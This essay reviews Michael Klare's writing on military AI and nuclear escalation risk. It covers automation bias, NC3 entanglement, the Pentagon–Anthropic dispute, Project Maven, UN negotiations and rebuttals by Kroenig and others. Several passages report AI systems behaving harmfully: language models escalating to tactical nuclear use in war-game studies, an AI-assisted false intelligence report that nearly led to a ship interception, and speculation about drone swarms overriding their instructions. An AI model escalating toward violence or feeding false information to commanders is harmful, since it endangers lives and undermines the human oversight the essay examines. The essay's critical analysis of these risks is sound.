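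Klare gives several reasons to distrust the software. It can't tell a routine troop rotation from preparations for an attack, though an analyst who understands the politics might. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed sides, because there have been none. And people under stress tend to accept a computer's output, a habit called "automation bias." His example of someone who didn't is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 received an electronic warning of American missiles and correctly told his superiors that it was a computer error. Klare also borrows the idea of a "flash war" from Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security. In a flash war, each side's computers react to the other's, like the trading programs in a stock market crash.

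In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that attacks could now come so fast that the United States might need an AI system to detect them and order a response based on decisions made in advance. Shanahan rejected this idea at Georgetown, saying "No. We do not."

Shanahan's later warnings have moved closer to Klare's. In September 2025 he wrote in Arms Control Today that AI systems which combine many sources of data "may create false confidence in the information" that leaders depend on (quoted in Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). He developed the point at an ACA event on September 11, 2026. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said the worst risks may come less from AI with authority over nuclear weapons than from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. He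 distinguished nuclear command and control, the authority to give orders, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. A rule that only a human may order a launch protects command and control but does little for NC3.

### An illustration: one crisis from first strike to launch decision

Klare describes the four routes mostly one at a time. The sequence below is an illustration, not a forecast. It begins with a naval clash he imagines in the South China Sea, and the later steps apply his mechanisms to that clash.

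1. American and Chinese warships exchange fire, and both countries begin to mobilize ships and aircraft.
2. American commanders fear for their fleet. They fire conventional hypersonic missiles at Chinese radars and mobile launchers, while hackers disrupt the command network. They want to win the naval battle and nothing more.
3. Some of the launchers can also carry nuclear missiles, and some of the radars and links also serve China's nuclear forces. Beijing loses part of its warning system and can't reach some units.
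4. Chinese software combines the remaining data and reports a pattern that fits a disarming strike. China puts its nuclear forces on alert. American software detects the movement and reports preparations for a launch, so American forces go on alert too.
5. Chinese operators pick up another group of incoming missiles. China's leaders have perhaps a quarter of an hour to decide whether the warheads are nuclear and whether waiting would cost them the ability to retaliate. They either launch or wait.

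The first four steps are fairly easy to believe once a war has started. The last is much harder to believe, because it requires leaders to choose nuclear war on doubtful information. China also has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, though that would offer little protection if its leaders thought the other side had already used them. Klare doesn't estimate the probability of any step, so he can show that this sequence is possible but not how likely it is.

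Klare calls the report a primer, and it works well as one. It has no new data, models or war games. Its more than 200 endnotes mostly cite Pentagon documents, the Congressional Research Service, the AI commission, press coverage and other analysts. These sources are reliable on what the armed forces were buying. The Pentagon's budget request for 2023, for example, included $4.7 billion for hypersonic weapons and $1.1 billion for "core AI" research. On escalation, Klare relies heavily on a few people, especially Acton, so the chapters support one another less than they seem to. The incidents he can cite are Cold War false alarms that people caught in time. Russia's use of hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks in Ukraine is also a weak test of escalation risk, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

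### Kroenig's objection

In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown and the Atlantic Council, argued against this whole line of thought. He does not name Klare, but he cites Acton, as well as James Miller and Richard Fontaine, whose work on cyberattacks and escalation Klare uses.

Kroenig considers "use it or lose it" a false dilemma because a government in a crisis has many choices besides losing its weapons and firing them, and firing them is the most dangerous. This is a good objection to the last step of the illustration, and the Cold War false alarms support it. It is weaker when leaders believe that a nuclear attack has already begun, a case Kroenig mentions but doesn't answer separately. Damage to NC3 also removes some of the other choices, since a country has to be able to contact its surviving submarines. Soviet leaders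 worried enough about this to build Perimeter, a system that would let launch officers retaliate if Moscow had been destroyed.

Kroenig argues more broadly that a technology's effect depends on who has it, since "bakers and arsonists" both use fire. He thinks the United States and its allies would use new weapons to defend the existing order, while Russia and China want to change it and might be tempted to seize territory. He notes that Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and nuclear-armed opponents. He also thinks clear superiority may be safer than parity, because evenly matched rivals are more likely to misjudge each other's strength. He therefore wants the democracies to stay ahead, keep military technology from Russia and China, and accept arms control mainly where it preserves the present balance, whereas Klare wants the United States, Russia and China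 all to slow down.

Kroenig's complaint that writers on this subject treat countries as interchangeable is only partly true of Klare. He explains that Russia and China wanted hypersonic warheads largely to get past American missile defenses, while the United States wanted conventional missiles for regional wars. But Klare says little about who would start the war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits Kroenig's account of who would do so better than it fits an arms race among equals.

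Klare's argument is stronger on what happens after a war begins. Even if the United States fought only to defend Taiwan, it would have good reason to hit Chinese radars and launchers early, and China would face the same uncertainty whoever started the fighting. Kroenig also expects the nuclear danger to come from a regional war of this kind. An American lead in these weapons could therefore make war less likely but more dangerous if it broke out. Which policy is better depends on which effect is larger, and neither author tries to estimate that.

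### The remedies, and what governments have tried

Klare did not think one treaty could cover such different technologies. His last chapter proposes a series of steps, starting with the easiest:

- Campaigners, governments and Congress should make the risks better known through conferences and hearings.
- Scientists and arms control experts from the rival countries should meet privately, later joined by former officials.
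- Each country should act by itself where it can, for example by separating nuclear from conventional command networks and requiring senior approval for risky cyberattacks.
- Officials and officers should hold regular "strategic stability talks."
- Governments should then make joint pledges and finally binding agreements. The priorities are bans on attacks against NC3, measures to prevent swarm attacks on submarines and mobile missiles, and strict limits on automated decision systems.

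An earlier version, Klare's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020), put the official talks before the unilateral steps. He doesn't explain the change, but he probably made it because President Biden had suspended talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. An early press report, DefenseScoop's *Unchecked military adoption of emerging technologies comes with catastrophic risks, report warns*, pointed out that China and Russia were very unlikely to agree to formal measures.

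Governments have since made some progress on the easier steps. Kimball, who credits Klare's research, reviewed the record in a speech in Italy in July 2026. International summits on military AI met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, though with little support from the United States, Russia or China. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to adopt national policies saying the same, and in 2026 the United States and Russia both told a conference on the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty that they keep people involved in such decisions. An American-led declaration on military AI achieved less, because the published version dropped the human control of nuclear weapons included in its first draft in 2023, and the effort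 stalled under the second Trump administration.

Governments have made no progress on the harder steps. The major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how to put human control into practice, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in early 2026. No agreement bans attacks on NC3. On entanglement, the United States has done the opposite of what Klare recommended. In October 2024 the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, praised AI for its potential to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In March 2026 his successor told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission.

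## What has he said about AI since 2023, and how does it compare with events?

Klare's report on nuclear risks came out in February 2023, two months after ChatGPT. Much of his writing on AI since then is about what such programs might do in a war. He argues his views in The Nation, often in alarming terms, while in Arms Control Today he mostly reports and leaves out his opinions.

### From robot generals to data centers

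Klare's article *The Future of AI Is War* (July 2023) imagines a war run by "robot generals." American forces take their orders from JADC2, the Pentagon's battle-management network, and Russia and China have similar systems. When a clash near Taiwan escalates, JADC2 orders heavy bombing of bases in China, and after the Chinese hit back, it quickly decides to use tactical nuclear weapons. Any of these systems might also "hallucinate," the usual term for a language model generating false information, and report an attack that isn't happening.

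The magazine version goes a good deal further than *Assessing the Dangers*, in which people usually still gave the order, but its evidence does not support the stronger claim. Software has no authority over nuclear weapons in either the official description of JADC2 that Klare cites or the 2020 Army test he recounts.

In December 2023, *The Pentagon's Rush to Deploy AI-Enabled Weapons* compared a dispute at OpenAI with the debate over autonomous weapons at the United Nations and in Washington. OpenAI's board had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days. Klare saw both disputes as fights between people who wanted unrestricted research and people who feared where it would lead. The board said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, so the parallel is partly guesswork. Klare had better evidence when he discussed Replicator, a program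 that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap, disposable autonomous drones against China. By his account, Hicks gave safety one line and devoted the rest of her remarks to speed.

Two months later Klare turned to drones that coordinate with one another. In *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* (2024) he explained "emergent behavior," in which a group shows patterns that none of its members shows alone. He worried that a swarm ordered to destroy radars might work out its own tactics and hit a communications center that also serves nuclear forces. That concern is sensible and close to one in his report. But he also asked whether a swarm's "group-mind" might override its instructions, attack its own side or even end humanity. Emergence gives no reason to expect that, since in ants and starlings it comes from simple rules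 and doesn't require the group to think for itself.

Klare did some in-person reporting for *Meet the New Military-Industrial Complex* (2024). On March 5, 2024, he was one of about 20 journalists at Camp Pendleton, California, for Project Convergence, an exercise with 4,000 participants from the American services and six allies. It simulated a war in the western Pacific, and the main aim was to pass data from any sensor to any weapon. An Army official told him that one type of drone swarm in the exercise would work "after receiving very limited control from a human operator." Klare concluded that human control was shrinking fast. A press day is limited evidence for that conclusion, though the official's remark supports it.

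His account of the money is more solid. Congress gave Replicator $200 million for 2024, and another $500 million was promised in the 2025 budget. Hicks said the big arms manufacturers could not produce such drones quickly, so the Pentagon would rely more on start-ups. Klare also cited a New York Times count of at least 50 former national security officials working in defense-related venture capital or private equity.

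By October 2025 Klare was writing about more than weapons. *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and the infrastructure it needs. Klare defined an "Oppenheimer moment" as a time when senior officials unleash a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or first adopting rigorous safeguards. He wrote that in 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer and other leaders at Los Alamos kept developing the atomic bomb after it was no longer needed to counter a German one. In 2025 President Trump canceled a Biden order that required AI companies to test their advanced models for dangerous failures. That July he released an AI Action Plan meant to remove regulation and speed up data center construction.

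With both the atomic bomb and AI, people treated a race as a reason not to stop, but the comparison works less well for who made the decisions. The bomb was a secret government project, and President Truman approved its use. Private companies were already developing advanced AI under Biden, and Trump removed a fairly mild restraint on them.

Klare returned to the subject of resources when he wrote about data centers. He reported that five centers planned by OpenAI would need as much electricity as 3 million households, and that data centers might use as much as 12 percent of American electricity in 2028, which is the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's upper estimate. He expected higher bills and more carbon emissions, but he gives no figure for water use. He also assumes that supply will lag behind demand, as he had wrongly assumed about oil.

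### "AI Goes to War"

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI models, but said little about how it planned to use them. Klare inferred the intended uses from the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic. On February 26, 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials replied that they had no plans for either, but that no company could restrict how they used AI.

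On March 4 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which bars the department and its contractors from using the company's products, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the decision as a violation of due process and the First Amendment, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York.

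In *AI Goes to War*, published on March 19, 2026, Klare argued that the dispute revealed three military uses of AI: surveillance and targeting, autonomous weapons, and NC3, the nuclear command and warning network.

His example of targeting is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for militants' hideouts. Google worked on the software but gave up the contract after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over. Maven grew into a system that combines satellite images, government records, social media and other data. Klare asked whether it had helped choose targets in the strikes on Iran's leaders and wrote that it was "hard to imagine otherwise."

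For the wider campaign, Klare had an official account. A week earlier, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had told a Palantir conference about Maven's use in Iran, as Klare reported that May in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven, which had included Claude since late 2024, combined data into one picture of the battlefield, identified targets and suggested which unit should strike them. An officer could choose a target and the force to attack it by clicking on a screen.

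Klare criticizes Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires that their design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." He argues, citing unnamed analysts, that this wording is too loose. The armed services could leave people very little to decide, for example by adopting CODE, software that lets groups of drones find and attack targets under preset rules.

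Any rule does need some flexibility, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles allows less time for deliberation than a drone that hunts for people. Even the draft that diplomats discussed in Geneva in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control," according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Klare's objection is stronger on who decides, because under the directive the Pentagon alone judges what is appropriate.

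Klare ranks nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as the gravest of the three uses, but the dispute with Anthropic provides very little evidence about it. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether the company would oppose Claude's use in nuclear operations, such as shooting down enemy missiles, and Amodei reportedly said it would not. Missile defense is quite different from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

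Klare also writes that the Pentagon is adding AI to every part of NC3 during a ten-year modernization estimated to cost $154 billion, and that AI will propose responses ranging from limited strikes to full retaliation. He credits this only to "unclassified sources." The Strategic Command chief's testimony to Congress that month supports the general claim but not the detail about retaliation.

### Do language models favor escalation?

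To support his fear about NC3, Klare writes that Claude, ChatGPT and Llama have all shown "a tendency to favor escalatory actions" in war games, including the "precipitous use of nuclear weapons." He names no study, but the same three families of models appear in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

In each of those games, one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. It could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models in the study escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They rarely used nuclear weapons, so the study supports the first half of Klare's claim better than the second.

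Newer models went further in a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides announced what they meant to do, then moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

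All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game occasionally replaced one of GPT-5.2's moves with a more violent one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The 95 percent in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) covers alerts and threats, not the use of weapons.

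Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI used a different method and found much less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. Eight models chose actions from a list, and the researchers asked each model every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in under 2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, although a slightly older Claude model had crossed the tactical nuclear threshold most often in Payne's games.

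The studies' different setups probably explain much of the gap. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could lose, while the models in the benchmark answered one question at a time and could always pick "no escalation." Neither study included human players, so neither can show that models are more warlike than people, but Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier U.S.–China game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

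"Tendency" is therefore a fair word for long games against an opponent, but "precipitous" is too strong as a general description. Klare could have put more emphasis on how inconsistent the answers are. In the benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. A model that gives different answers to the same question isn't much use as an adviser in a crisis, which supports his demand for human oversight of every step.

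### Errors in a real war

In October 2025 Klare wrote that "AI will remain an unreliable, error-prone technology." He attributed hallucinations to the statistical method behind language models and thought engineers had made little progress in reducing them. Models have become far more capable since then, so the prediction needs qualifying. They are most dependable where a computer can check their work, as in mathematics and programming, but such checks are rarely possible in wartime intelligence.

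In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, a false report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. AI had helped to produce the report. The military had made plans to intercept the ship, according to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN for *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The episode is close to what Klare and Shanahan had warned about, with AI misleading the people who give the orders.

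Keeping a "human in the loop" would not prevent this by itself. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Klare's colleague Kimball (2026) calls the principle necessary but insufficient, partly because of automation bias.

AI's part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, is less certain. An American cruise missile hit the school on February 28 and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reported Central Command's preliminary assessment, which found that intelligence maps still failed to show that a former military base building was now a school. The building had also ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

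Klare took a careful position, accepting human error as the most likely cause and calling AI's role unclear. But the two explanations overlap. Somebody failed to update a map, and people are more likely to miss such a mistake when software proposes targets faster than they can check them. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. No fuller public findings seem to have followed.

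### The UN talks

Klare has followed the diplomacy on autonomous weapons mainly for Arms Control Today. Talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons work by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on these weapons aren't binding. In *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he wrote that the United States, Britain and many of their allies wanted voluntary codes of conduct, while a second camp of governments wanted binding rules.

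In late 2023, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to ask the secretary-general for a study of autonomous weapons. Klare dates the vote to October 12, but it seems to have taken place on November 1.

The American position then hardened. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) covered a Security Council debate that September, at which many speakers called for formal controls on military AI. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said his government would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI."

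In November 2025 the UN's First Committee passed a resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, and another on AI in nuclear command by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against the first, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It had supported a similar resolution the year before, as Klare pointed out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The United States also stayed away from a UN meeting on military AI in June 2026, which ended without consensus, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

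The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty either. Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, proposed to begin them. On November 21 the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Klare wrote in 2023 that the First Committee's vote laid the groundwork for binding limits, but so far it has led mostly to more talks.

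### The case for military AI

American officials had serious reasons to prefer voluntary rules. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told a UN audience in November 2023 that nobody could predict what AI would be able to do in one year or five. A treaty written around today's weapons could soon be out of date, while a promise to test systems rigorously and be able to switch them off also applies to future systems.

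The American approach also covered software for intelligence and logistics, as the trade publication Breaking Defense noted. That breadth looks more important since the Iran war, because a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve. Russia might never accept a treaty. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said of human control in 2023, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

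Klare answers that governments signing the American declaration don't have to show that they comply, and face no penalty if they don't. The effort stalled under the next administration, which supports his argument. But Klare doesn't explain in his articles how a treaty would restrain Russia, or how inspectors would tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one when the difference may be in the software.

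Hicks justified Replicator by arguing that China has "more ships, more missiles, more people," and that the United States can't match it item by item. Large numbers of cheap drones would be hard to plan for and hit. If they made an invasion of Taiwan look hopeless, they might prevent a war. Klare doesn't respond to this argument directly. He warns in his account of Project Convergence that a war on that scale could turn nuclear, but he doesn't suggest another way to offset China's numbers.

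In 2025 Klare forecast that rivals would match American progress in AI fairly soon, and probably for less money. The best Chinese models were still some months behind the American ones in late 2026, though close enough that Jensen and colleagues included four of them among their eight "frontier" models. If the gap stays that small, an American lead won't last long, but an American pause could also put China ahead.

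Supporters of autonomy also say it can save lives. A drone that enters a dangerous place first spares a soldier the risk, and Klare doesn't dispute this. As for civilians, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected "substantial military and even humanitarian benefit" from well-designed systems, and American officials say such weapons can obey the laws of war. A machine doesn't shoot out of fear or anger, and software with current data might have recognized the building in Minab as a school.

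Klare quotes the commission's sentence but discusses only its second half, about the risk of unintended escalation. Elsewhere he answers that autonomous weapons might "go rogue" or fail to tell civilians from fighters. They might, but people make such mistakes too, and neither Klare nor the officials he quotes give figures on whether people or weapons would make more of them.
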